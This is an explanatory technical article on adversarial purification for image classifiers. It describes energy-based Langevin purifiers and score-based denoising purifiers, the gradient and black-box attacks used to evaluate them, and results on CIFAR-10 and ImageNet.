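# Adversarial purification with energy-based, score-based and diffusion models

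## What adversarial purification is and how it is tested

Adversarial purification defends machine-learning classifiers, mostly image classifiers, against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong answer. A generative model, which has learned to produce data resembling its training set, transforms every input, attacked or not, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The generative model and the procedure for running it are together called the purifier. The classifier is called the base classifier, and it has usually trained only on clean data. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) introduced an early purifier that replaces each image with a close match from an image-generating network. PixelDefend, from the same period, uses a model that generates images piece by piece. Most later purifiers use energy-based models, learned scores or diffusion models.

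### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that is very close to an ordinary input $x$ but that the classifier gets wrong. The threat model defines how close $x'$ must be by specifying what the attacker may change and by how much. It also specifies what the attacker knows about the defence.

Most experiments use two image collections: CIFAR-10, which has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes. Colour values run from 0 to 1. For a perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, an $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the largest change to any colour value, $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight brightness levels out of 255, and 4/255 on ImageNet. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$, usually at 0.5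 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. The $\ell_2$ limit therefore permits less total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted these limits for their public ranking of defences because changes this small should not alter an image's true label. They add that resisting such changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

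Some attacks leave colour values alone and move the pixels. The StAdv attack, introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), gives every pixel a small displacement. The attacker optimises the displacements to fool the classifier and penalises differences between neighbours, so that the picture bends smoothly. The result can be far from the original in $\ell_2$ distance and still look the same to a person, just as a photograph shifted by one pixel does. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the diffusion purifier DiffPure and tested it against StAdv with a limit of 0.05 on that attack's own scale. The same comparison set the $\ell_2$ limit at 1 instead of 0.5, so two results labelled "$\ell_2$" may come from different tests.

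Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the whole system, purifier plus base classifier, labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack within a stated limit. Ideally an image would count as robust only if no permitted perturbation could change its label, but checking this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the system still labels correctly. A better attack might have changed some of those labels, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity". A defence whose adversarial examples are hard to find can score as well as one that has few.

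### Changing the classifier or cleaning the input

The main rival to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss (high when it is wrong about the label $y$), $\theta$ is its weights, and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner part searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to cope with it. In practice, this means attacking the training images repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, also note that the network may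 remain vulnerable to any attack not used in training.

Purification leaves the base classifier $f$ unchanged and computes $f(T(x))$, where $T$ is the purifier. The purifier is trained on clean images, with no attacks and usually no labels. One purifier can therefore, in principle, protect any classifier for the same kind of image, including those already in use. Its training also doesn't tie it to one type of perturbation. The potential gain is large because a classifier with ordinary training has almost no robust accuracy.

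A purifier has to remove the perturbation while preserving the class, and these goals conflict. If $T$ returns its input unchanged, it preserves the class but leaves the perturbation in place. If $T$ ignores the input and generates a new image, it removes the perturbation, but the system can then only guess the label and will be right about one time in ten on CIFAR-10. Useful purifiers lie between these extremes. Nothing in an image marks which faint details came from the attacker and which distinguish, say, a cat from a small dog, so a transformation strong enough to erase the perturbation tends to erase some of the details that identify the class, on clean images as well as attacked ones.

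### Density, energy and score

The generative models in question all describe a probability density $p(x)$ over images, high where images resemble the training data and low elsewhere. The working assumption behind purification is that an attack pushes an image towards lower density, so that moving it back towards higher density should undo the damage. An energy-based model (EBM) expresses the density through an energy $E(x)$, a single number that a neural network computes for each image:

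$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx$$

Low energy means high probability. The normalising constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is hopeless to compute, because the integral runs over every possible image. Purification gets by without it. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every image, its gradient with respect to $x$ is zero, and

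$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x E(x)$$

The left-hand side is the score. It gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises its log-probability fastest. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which points back to the mean and grows in magnitude as $x$ moves away from it. A researcher can train a network to compute the energy and then differentiate it, or train one to output the score directly. Langevin sampling repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds random noise. Diffusion models learn scores for images at many levels of noise.

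The score does not depend on the label. It points towards more probable images of any class, so a purifier that follows it from an attacked image of a cat may produce a plausible image of a dog.

### The attacks that serve as tests

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit, computes how the loss changes with each colour value, and moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the permitted region, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point, and then repeats the whole cycle. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit one round is

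$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)$$

with $\Pi$ for the move back into the region.

The easiest way to test a purifier with PGD is to attack the base classifier alone and feed the resulting images to the full system. This preprocessor-blind attack is a weak test because, as Uesato and colleagues explain, the full system may have many adversarial examples that differ from the classifier's. An attack on the complete system cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to under 10%. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, including the purifier, and recent work often reports both kinds of attack, as *PurSAMERE* (2026) does. However, an attack described as adaptive may still be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that had already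 been tested with adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and must be tailored to each defence.

To run PGD on $f(T(x))$ the attacker needs a gradient through the purifier, which may be random, very long or not differentiable at all. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, supplied the usual workaround, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the purifier normally in the forward direction, but substitutes a simple stand-in for it when computing the gradient. Since a purified image should look much like its input, the stand-in is often the identity function:

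$$\nabla_x f(T(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = T(x)}$$

The attacker finds a change that would damage the purified image and applies it to the original. This takes little compute but is inexact. A full-gradient attack instead differentiates through the purifier's actual steps.

Randomness calls for expectation over transformation (EOT). If the same image comes out differently on every run, a gradient from one run is a noisy guide, so the attacker averages over $H$ runs:

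$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_x f(T_h(x))$$

The defender can average too, as in *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), which defines the system's prediction as the average of the classifier's outputs over many purifications of one image. BPDA and EOT are easy to combine, and "BPDA+EOT" is a common test in papers on purification.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are forms of PGD with different losses and an automatically adjusted step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein average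 20 gradients per step and drop FAB, because its examples are so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail.

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 limit. But Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers and those that run an optimisation loop on each input, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Many purifiers are excluded by one or both of these rules. The concern was reasonable, since *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack succeeds less often against diffusion purifiers than plain PGD with EOT does.

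Black-box attacks use only the system's outputs. Square, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) presented in *Square Attack*, tries changes in randomly placed square patches and keeps those that help. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient by trial. The attacker draws a random vector $v$ of plus and minus ones, measures the loss at $x + cv$ and at $x - cv$ for a small $c$, and computes

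$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+cv) - L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v$$

before averaging over many such draws. Neither method needs a usable gradient from the defence. They also give a check on other attacks. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so when a black-box attack wins, Athalye and colleagues advise suspecting the gradients.

### Why a random, many-step purifier is hard to test

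A purifier may apply a neural network hundreds of times to one image. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. The chain of steps also behaves like an extremely deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against diffusion purifiers to these two problems and to randomness.

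For years researchers avoided the memory problem by using approximate gradients, which can make a defence look better than it is. BPDA is one such method. In 2020 Mitch Hill and colleagues called BPDA+EOT the strongest known attack on defences of this type. But *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026), which Hill co-wrote, lists BPDA among the methods that gave false security about energy-based purifiers. MEFA uses checkpointing to compute the exact gradient. The attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. The memory for backpropagation no longer grows with the number of steps, but the attack needs more computation.

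Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the system mislabels a certain image in 5% of runs, whether or not the image has been attacked. An evaluator who checks the image once after each of 50 attack steps and stops at the first error will count the attack as a success 92% of the time. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 purifications but stayed correct with about 150. Du and colleagues therefore save the attacked images first and score them afterwards on many fresh runs.

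Testing a purifier also takes a lot of computation. Attacking a 100-step purifier for 100 iterations, with 20 runs averaged at each, takes 200,000 forward passes through the generative network for a single image. Evaluators therefore test fewer images. Nie and colleagues measured most of their robust accuracies on 512 test images, which gives a figure near 70% a standard error of about two points. Evaluators may also stop an attack too soon. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of purifiers for the inputs of AI agents, a longer run of the same attack on 20 web-shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points. Evaluators can also check an attack by raising the limit on the perturbation until the defence should fail. At 128/255 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so if a classifier still scores well above chance there, the attack is not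 working.

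## Langevin sampling from an energy-based model

In 2020 Hill and colleagues presented a purifier that made an ordinary classifier roughly as robust as adversarial training does, when tested with the attacks of the time. They separately trained two networks on the same images: a standard classifier, trained without adversarial examples, and a small EBM with fewer than 700,000 weights, trained without labels. To classify an image, they run a long Langevin chain from it, using the EBM's gradient, and pass the result to the classifier.

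### The purification step by step

An EBM's density is what physicists call a Gibbs density, and here the energy $E(x;\theta)$ comes from a network with weights $\theta$. Purification starts from the image as received, $X_0 = x$, and repeats the Langevin update

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E(X_k;\theta) + \tau Z_k$$

Here $Z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise for every colour value, and $\tau$ is the step size. Hill and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01 and take 1,500 steps. The gradient term moves the image slightly towards lower energy, while the noise keeps the chain from getting stuck in the nearest energy minimum. With this noise and small steps, a very long chain visits images in proportion to their probability under the model.

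Without the gradient, the accumulated noise from 1,500 steps would shift a typical colour value by $0.01\sqrt{1500} \approx 0.39$, many times what the attacker may add. The image stays recognisable only because the gradient keeps counteracting the noise.

### Losing the perturbation but keeping the class

A Langevin chain is a Markov chain, so each step depends only on the current image. In the long run it converges to the model's distribution, whatever image it started from. Hill and colleagues call this memoryless behaviour. It guarantees that the perturbation eventually stops affecting the output, but the original image stops affecting it too. A picture of a cat would be as likely to become a truck as to stay a cat.

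Real chains tend to preserve an image's class because they mix slowly. The energy landscape has valleys of plausible images separated by ridges of implausible ones. A chain explores its own valley fairly quickly but rarely crosses a ridge, which is called metastable behaviour. Statisticians usually regard this as a defect of Langevin sampling, but it is useful for purification because there is a period when the chain has lost the fine details of its starting point and is still in the same valley.

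A single colour value with a bell-curve density shows how a chain can lose one thing and keep another. If the energy is $(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, the update becomes

$$X_{k+1} - \mu = \Big(1 - \frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)(X_k - \mu) + \tau Z_k$$

so the initial distance from the mean shrinks by a constant factor at every step. For a narrow curve with $\sigma = 0.1$ the factor is 0.995. About 95% of the initial offset remains after 10 steps, 61% after 100, and less than 0.1% after 1,500. For a broad curve with $\sigma = 0.5$, 74% still remains after 1,500 steps. The chain thus removes offsets in directions where natural images vary little and largely preserves them where natural images vary a lot. The energy of real images is far more complicated than this, but the example also points to a weakness. An attacker who can find the broad directions and put the perturbation there should see much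 of it survive.

The argument also requires the valleys to match the classes that the classifier distinguishes. The EBM's training does not enforce this because it uses no labels. Hill and colleagues report that the match arises by itself, citing as evidence that the classifier still labels most clean images correctly after 1,500 steps.

Hill and colleagues also compared the energies of natural and attacked images, and found that attacked images tended to have higher energy, but only marginally. They were checking the common assumption that attacks push images into improbable regions. *Your Classifier Can Do More*, a 2025 paper on energy-based classifiers, likewise gives adversarial samples as an example of low-density data that should receive high energy. Because the energy difference is slight, the gradient has little tendency to undo the attack in particular, so the defence seems to depend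 heavily on the long random exploration.

### Training a model whose long chains stay realistic

EBM training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates. The gradient of the training loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta E(X_i^+;\theta) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta E(X_i^-;\theta)$$

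where the $X_i^+$ are training images and the $X_i^-$ come from Langevin chains run on the current model. Long chains cost too much to run at every update, so researchers use short ones, often of about 100 steps.

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, showed that this shortcut usually produces a faulty model. The network can adjust the strength of its gradient so that a chain reaches realistic images just at the last step used in training. If the chain runs for longer than it did in training, it keeps moving to lower energies, where the images have oversaturated colours and no longer resemble the training data. Nijkamp and colleagues call this non-convergent learning and found it in every earlier model of this kind. Convergent learning, in which short and long chains both give realistic images, required carefully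 sized Langevin noise and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, seemed to hinder it.

But Adam quickly produces realistic short-run samples, so Hill and colleagues used it for the first 50,000 training batches. They then switched to SGD with a low learning rate, which gradually made the long-run samples realistic too. This took about a fifth of the computation that the earlier convergent method needed, and it worked on CIFAR-10.

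Training with 100-step chains can stabilise chains of 1,500 steps or more because each update continues from a bank of previously generated images instead of starting afresh. One image can therefore pass through thousands of steps during training. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *EBM Life Cycle*, add that the weights must change slowly by this stage, so that the pieces of chain run at successive updates amount to one long chain on nearly the same model.

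To test how much convergence matters for defence, Hill and colleagues trained a second EBM with the same architecture but used Adam throughout. Its long chains produced oversaturated images that the classifier could not label, whether or not the original images had been attacked. Stopping earlier would have avoided the oversaturation, but short chains gave no protection.

### The number of steps, and two earlier defences

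With the convergent model, Hill and colleagues varied the chain length and attacked 1,000 test images with BPDA+EOT at each setting. Robustness was almost zero up to 100 steps, then rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robust accuracy, clean accuracy and computing time.

This experiment helps to explain why two earlier EBM defences had achieved little with 10 steps. IGEBM, by Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch, and JEM, by Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, each use a single network both to classify and to purify. JEM starts from the numbers that a classifier computes for each class, its logits $f(x)[y]$, and defines the energy as

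$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a classifier's predicted probabilities unchanged. JEM uses this freedom to represent how probable the image is. Training combines the usual classification loss with the EBM loss. Grathwohl and colleagues expected some robustness because EBM training resembles adversarial training. Both use gradients to create images that strongly activate some output of the network, then change the weights to reduce that activation.

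Hill and colleagues compared the three models on CIFAR-10 under a preprocessor-blind PGD attack at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Model | No purification | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 95.3 / 0.0 | 95.9 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 78.9 |
| IGEBM | 47.1 / 32.2 | 48.9 / 36.7 | 48.7 / 37.5 |
| JEM | 92.8 / 9.3 | 90.9 / 12.6 | 75.5 / 23.8 |

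IGEBM has most of its robustness without purification, and it misclassifies more than half of clean images. JEM gains a little robustness from the longer chain but loses 17 percentage points of clean accuracy. Hill and colleagues attribute both results to non-convergent training. This is plausible because long chains from both models produce oversaturated images, but the networks also differ in size and design. The experiment that used Adam throughout training is better evidence because it changed only the optimiser. IGEBM also confines the chain to a small region around the input, so part of the perturbation can remain regardless of the number of steps.

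### Judging a random defence by its average

Hill and colleagues average the classifier's logits over many purifications of the same image. The ideal version of their defended classifier is the expected value over all possible chains:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(T_h(x))$$

$T(x)$ is random, but its expectation $F(x)$ is a fixed function of the image. Nobody can compute $F(x)$ exactly, but the average over $H$ chains gets closer to it as $H$ grows. The defense uses $H = 150$ and chooses the class with the highest average logit.

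The number of chains matters most for borderline images. Suppose the correct class scores 1 higher on average than the next-highest class, but this gap varies between chains with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging over 10 chains gives the wrong answer about one time in four. With 150 chains this happens less than 1% of the time, so an evaluator is much less likely to mistake a chance error for a successful attack.

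Attacking with 150 chains at every step would take too much computation, so Hill and colleagues use 15 to calculate the attack gradient and check for errors. When an error appears, they retest with 150 fresh chains and count the attack as successful only if the error remains. They found that using more than 20 to 30 chains barely strengthened the attack, so using 15 slightly favours the defence.

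Evaluating the average is fair as long as the defender deploys the average. The resulting accuracy applies to a system that runs 225,000 Langevin steps for each image. It does not apply to a classifier that runs a single chain to save time, which is less reliable.

### Results against the attacks of the time

On CIFAR-10 the averaged system has a clean accuracy of 84.12%, about 11 points below the undefended classifier. Accuracy falls to 78.91% against the preprocessor-blind attack and 54.90% against BPDA+EOT. For the adaptive test, Hill and colleagues ran 50 attack steps on the entire test set and repeated the attack from five random starting points. They compared the result with three forms of adversarial training: the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, a variant called TRADES that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, and a semi-supervised version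 that also learns from extra unlabelled images.

| Defence | Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM purification | BPDA+EOT | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| Standard adversarial training | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | PGD | 84.9 | 56.4 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial training | PGD | 89.7 | 62.5 |

This result was striking because the classifier had never trained on an attacked image. Earlier purifiers did much worse in the same comparison. For example, MALADE, which also used Langevin sampling, kept less than 1% accuracy. The purifier also did well against $\ell_2$ attacks, which the adversarially trained models in the comparison had not been trained to resist.

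However, the attacks in the table are not equally strong. PGD used the exact gradients of the adversarially trained networks, while BPDA only approximated the gradient of the 1,500-step purifier. The purification figure therefore probably overstates robustness by more than the adversarial training figures do.

Results on other datasets suggest that the chain destroys fine detail. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, clean accuracy was 92.23% and robust accuracy 67.55%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was only 51.66%, while an undefended network of the same type reaches 81.3% in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022). Telling CIFAR-100's hundred classes apart takes finer detail than telling ten apart, and Hill and colleagues suggest that more stable images would help where precise details matter.

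### Does chaos remove the perturbation or hide it?

Hill and colleagues give a further reason for the defence's success. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points follow paths that soon diverge. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures how fast:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{|\delta X(t)|}{|\delta X(0)|}$$

where $\delta X(t)$ is the tiny gap between the two paths at time $t$. If $\lambda$ is positive, the gap grows exponentially. They multiplied the Langevin noise by various factors and estimated $\lambda$ for each. With weak noise it was about zero, and with strong noise it was positive. The normal setting lies just inside the chaotic range, which is also where the model produces its most realistic images. They conclude that BPDA cannot find informative gradients, because the chain magnifies every small change that the attacker makes between one attempt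 and the next.

The averaged classifier $F$ depends on the distribution of outcomes over many chains, so divergent paths do not imply that the perturbation has gone. Two nearby images can follow very different paths and still produce the same distribution, in which case $F$ treats them alike and the purification has worked. If the distributions differ, an adversarial example may exist, and chaos only makes it harder to find, because the gradient along any one path is enormous and erratic and the attacker must average a great many of them. The Lyapunov exponent is positive in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

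The accuracy figures are more informative. If 1,500 steps erased all trace of every permitted perturbation, no attack could push accuracy much below the clean level. BPDA+EOT lowered it by 29 points, so for roughly that share of test images, enough of the perturbation survived to change the average prediction. The preprocessor-blind attack lowered accuracy by only 5 points, so the chain works well against perturbations computed without regard to it, but much less well against those designed to survive it. To the extent that chaos deprives BPDA of useful gradients, a better attack may find adversarial examples that BPDA missed, which makes the 54.90% a less reliable measure of the defence's robustness.

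Earlier tests of IGEBM and JEM had already suggested a similar problem. Their developers attacked them by differentiating through the entire Langevin chain, which in theory gives the ideal attack. Yet Hill and colleagues did at least as much damage, and in some cases far more, by attacking only the base classifiers. Hill and colleagues suspected that the complicated derivatives had obscured the gradient. An attack on a long chain therefore needs exact gradients and enough averaging to make them usable.

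### Later tests and later energy-based purifiers

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), the first large independent study of such defences, tested nine methods that run an iterative procedure on each input. It lists the Langevin defence among those not evaluated. Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA with the identity function can be weak against purifiers with many steps. For one such purifier, whose developers had reported 51.02% accuracy against an attack on the classifier alone, they averaged the attack gradients over all the intermediate images and cut accuracy to 3.7%. Another purifier, which was score-based, fell from 69.71% under BPDA+EOT to 33.7% when they differentiated through its steps. These purifiers differ from a 1,500-step Langevin chain, so the size of the drops does not carry over to the Langevin defence.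 But the findings, like the MEFA paper's later criticism of BPDA, are a reason to read the 54.90% as the result of one particular attack.

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues simplified the training. Their first EBM stayed stable for 100,000 steps or more, but the defence used fewer than 2,000, so the new model only has to be stable over the shorter range. At each training update, they replace each image in the bank with a probability of 5%, using a fresh image from a pretrained generator. At 100 steps per update, an image lasts about 2,000 steps on average. The chain eventually produces defective images beyond its intended range, but the model defends about as well as the old one. This weakens the explanation based on memoryless convergence, because the distribution that such a chain would eventually reach is not one of realistic images. The defence needs enough mixing within a valley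 before the images deteriorate.

Against BPDA+EOT on CIFAR-10, the new purifier had a robust accuracy of 56.7%, slightly above the 54.90% reported in 2020, but its clean accuracy of 79% was five points lower. Hill and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, using 200 Langevin steps and a perturbation limit of 2/255, half the usual limit. Clean accuracy was 68.4% and robust accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 60.9% and 43.4% for a fast form of adversarial training at the same limit. When Hill and colleagues gave the attack four times as many steps and more chains per gradient, robust accuracy on a sample of 1,600 images was 38%. They call this consistent with the main result, though it is nearly four points lower.

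Work on JEM aimed instead at better classifiers and image generators. *JEM++* (2021) made training faster and more stable, but robustness stayed about the same, below that of adversarial training. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 96% and again found robustness similar to JEM's, this time under attacks that included BPDA and EOT. Using more Langevin steps during training made these classifiers noticeably less robust. The suggested reason is that longer chains generate images closer to the real data, and raising the energy of such images makes the energy landscape steeper around real ones. So although more steps can help a separate EBM purify an image, they can reduce robustness when used to train the classifier itself.

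Yoon and colleagues objected that the Langevin approach is too slow to be practical because it takes more than 1,000 steps per image. They also objected that training fits the wrong quantity, the energy, when purification uses only its gradient. Unless the fit is perfect, a good estimate of the energy does not ensure a good estimate of its gradient.

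## Denoising with a learned score

Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the long Langevin chain with about ten steps. Its network learns to output the score directly, instead of an energy, by removing random noise from training images. ADP also adds noise to every input before cleaning it, as diffusion purifiers later did.

### Learning the score by removing noise

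Fitting a network $s_\theta(x)$ to the score of natural images is hard because the true score is unknown. In 2005, Aapo Hyvärinen found a training loss that doesn't require the true score, but it needs the derivative of every output with respect to the corresponding input, which takes too long to compute for an image with 3,072 colour values. Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent described in 2011, avoids these derivatives by training on noisy images.

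Take a clean image $x$ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, giving $\tilde x = x + \sigma z$. For a fixed $x$, the noisy image follows a bell curve centred on $x$, and the score of that curve is $-(\tilde x - x)/\sigma^2$. Whoever added the noise knows this quantity exactly, so it can serve as the target:

$$\ell(\theta,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\| s_\theta(\tilde x) + \frac{\tilde x - x}{\sigma^2}\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{2\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde x + \sigma^2 s_\theta(\tilde x) - x\big\|^2$$

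In the second form, $\tilde x + \sigma^2 s_\theta(\tilde x)$ is a guess at the clean image, and the loss is the squared error of the guess. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is, so the best possible network satisfies

$$\tilde x + \sigma^2 s^*(\tilde x) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x]$$

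The minimiser is therefore a denoiser. It is also a score. The density of noisy images is $p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \int p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde x; x, \sigma^2 I)\,dx$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve. Differentiating inside the integral and dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ gives

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] - \tilde x}{\sigma^2} = s^*(\tilde x)$$

This result is Tweedie's formula. The network therefore learns the score of slightly noisy data, which is close to the score of the real data when $\sigma$ is small.

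Denoising score matching penalises errors in the gradient itself, which avoids the weakness that Yoon and colleagues saw in energy training, where the gradient is only a by-product. If a learned energy is wrong by a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.01 units, the energy is almost perfect, but its gradient is off by as much as 6.3. Yoon and colleagues also conjectured that a network trained as a denoiser should suit purification better, because purification is a kind of denoising. A weak point in this conjecture is that an attacker's perturbation is not Gaussian noise.

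Their network follows a design by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon and has 29.7 million weights. For CIFAR-10, it trains on 232 noise levels, with standard deviations from 50, which hides the image completely, down to about 0.008.

### The algorithm

ADP purifies an image $x'$ as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ to get $x_0 = x' + \varepsilon$.
2. Move along the score, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha_t\, s_\theta(x_t)$, without adding further noise.
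3. Stop when the length of the score falls below 0.001, or after a fixed number of steps.
4. Repeat the whole procedure ten times with fresh noise, average the classifier's output probabilities, and choose the class with the highest average.

The initial noise makes the adversarial perturbation small by comparison and turns the input into the kind of image on which the network trained. The noise's standard deviation, 0.25, is about eight times the largest permitted change to a colour value. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an $\ell_2$ length of about 14, against at most 1.74 for the perturbation. The value 0.25 comes from a rule of thumb, the median distance between images divided by the square root of the number of colour values.

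Unlike Langevin steps, these steps are deterministic, so they aren't guaranteed to eventually sample from the model's distribution. However, Yoon and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster without the added noise.

The step sizes $\alpha_t$ adapt to each image. Near the current point, suppose that the network's output resembles $-(x-\mu)/\sigma_t$, which points to some nearby clean image $\mu$. A step of size $\alpha_t = \lambda\sigma_t$ then covers a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance to $\mu$. The scale $\sigma_t$ is unknown, so ADP estimates it by taking a tiny trial step to $x'_t = x_t + \delta s_\theta(x_t)$ and checking how much the output shrinks. Under the same assumption it shrinks by a factor of $1 - \delta/\sigma_t$. Write $u$ for the output at $x_t$ and $v$ for the output at $x'_t$. Solving for $\sigma_t$ then gives

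$$\alpha_t = \lambda\delta\,\frac{\|u\|^2}{\|u\|^2 - u\cdot v}$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Taken literally, ten such steps would cover only about 40% of the distance to $\mu$. The formula gives longer steps wherever the output changes more slowly than the assumption implies.

ADP evaluates its score network 200 times per image, in ten runs of ten steps with two evaluations per step. The averaged Langevin defence takes 225,000 steps but uses a much smaller network. Croce and colleagues measured ADP's running time at 176 times that of the classifier alone.

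### What the initial noise changed

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with and without the initial noise. In the two joint attacks, the attacker also tries to keep the purifier from changing the image, by steering along the score or by using the difference between the image and its purified version. With initial noise, all the attacks except SPSA average gradients over 15 runs (EOT).

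| Attack | Without initial noise (%) | With noise, σ = 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 90.60 | 86.14 |
| BPDA | 76.87 | 70.01 |
| Joint, using the score | 80.81 | 70.61 |
| Joint, using the purified image | 80.58 | 78.39 |
| SPSA (black-box) | 47.6 | 80.80 |

Without noise, the black-box attack SPSA reduced accuracy to 47.6%, while BPDA, a white-box attack, left it at 76.87%. Athalye and colleagues describe it as a warning sign when a black-box attack is stronger than a white-box one. An attacker who knows the defence's weights can also run SPSA, so accuracy under the best white-box attack is at most 47.6%. BPDA missed many adversarial examples that SPSA found because the gradients it followed did not lead to them.

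A purifier suppresses some changes to the input and lets others through, but BPDA's identity approximation treats every change as if it passed through intact. BPDA may therefore use the whole perturbation on changes that the purifier removes. SPSA measures the loss after purification, so its estimates reflect only the changes that remain.

With noise, the order reverses and the warning sign disappears. This may not reflect greater robustness, because the noise also weakens SPSA as a test. SPSA compares the loss at two nearby points, and random noise in the purifier makes the two losses differ even when the points are the same. The versions with and without noise also use different step sizes. The adaptive step sizes worked poorly without noise, so Yoon and colleagues replaced them with a hand-tuned schedule.

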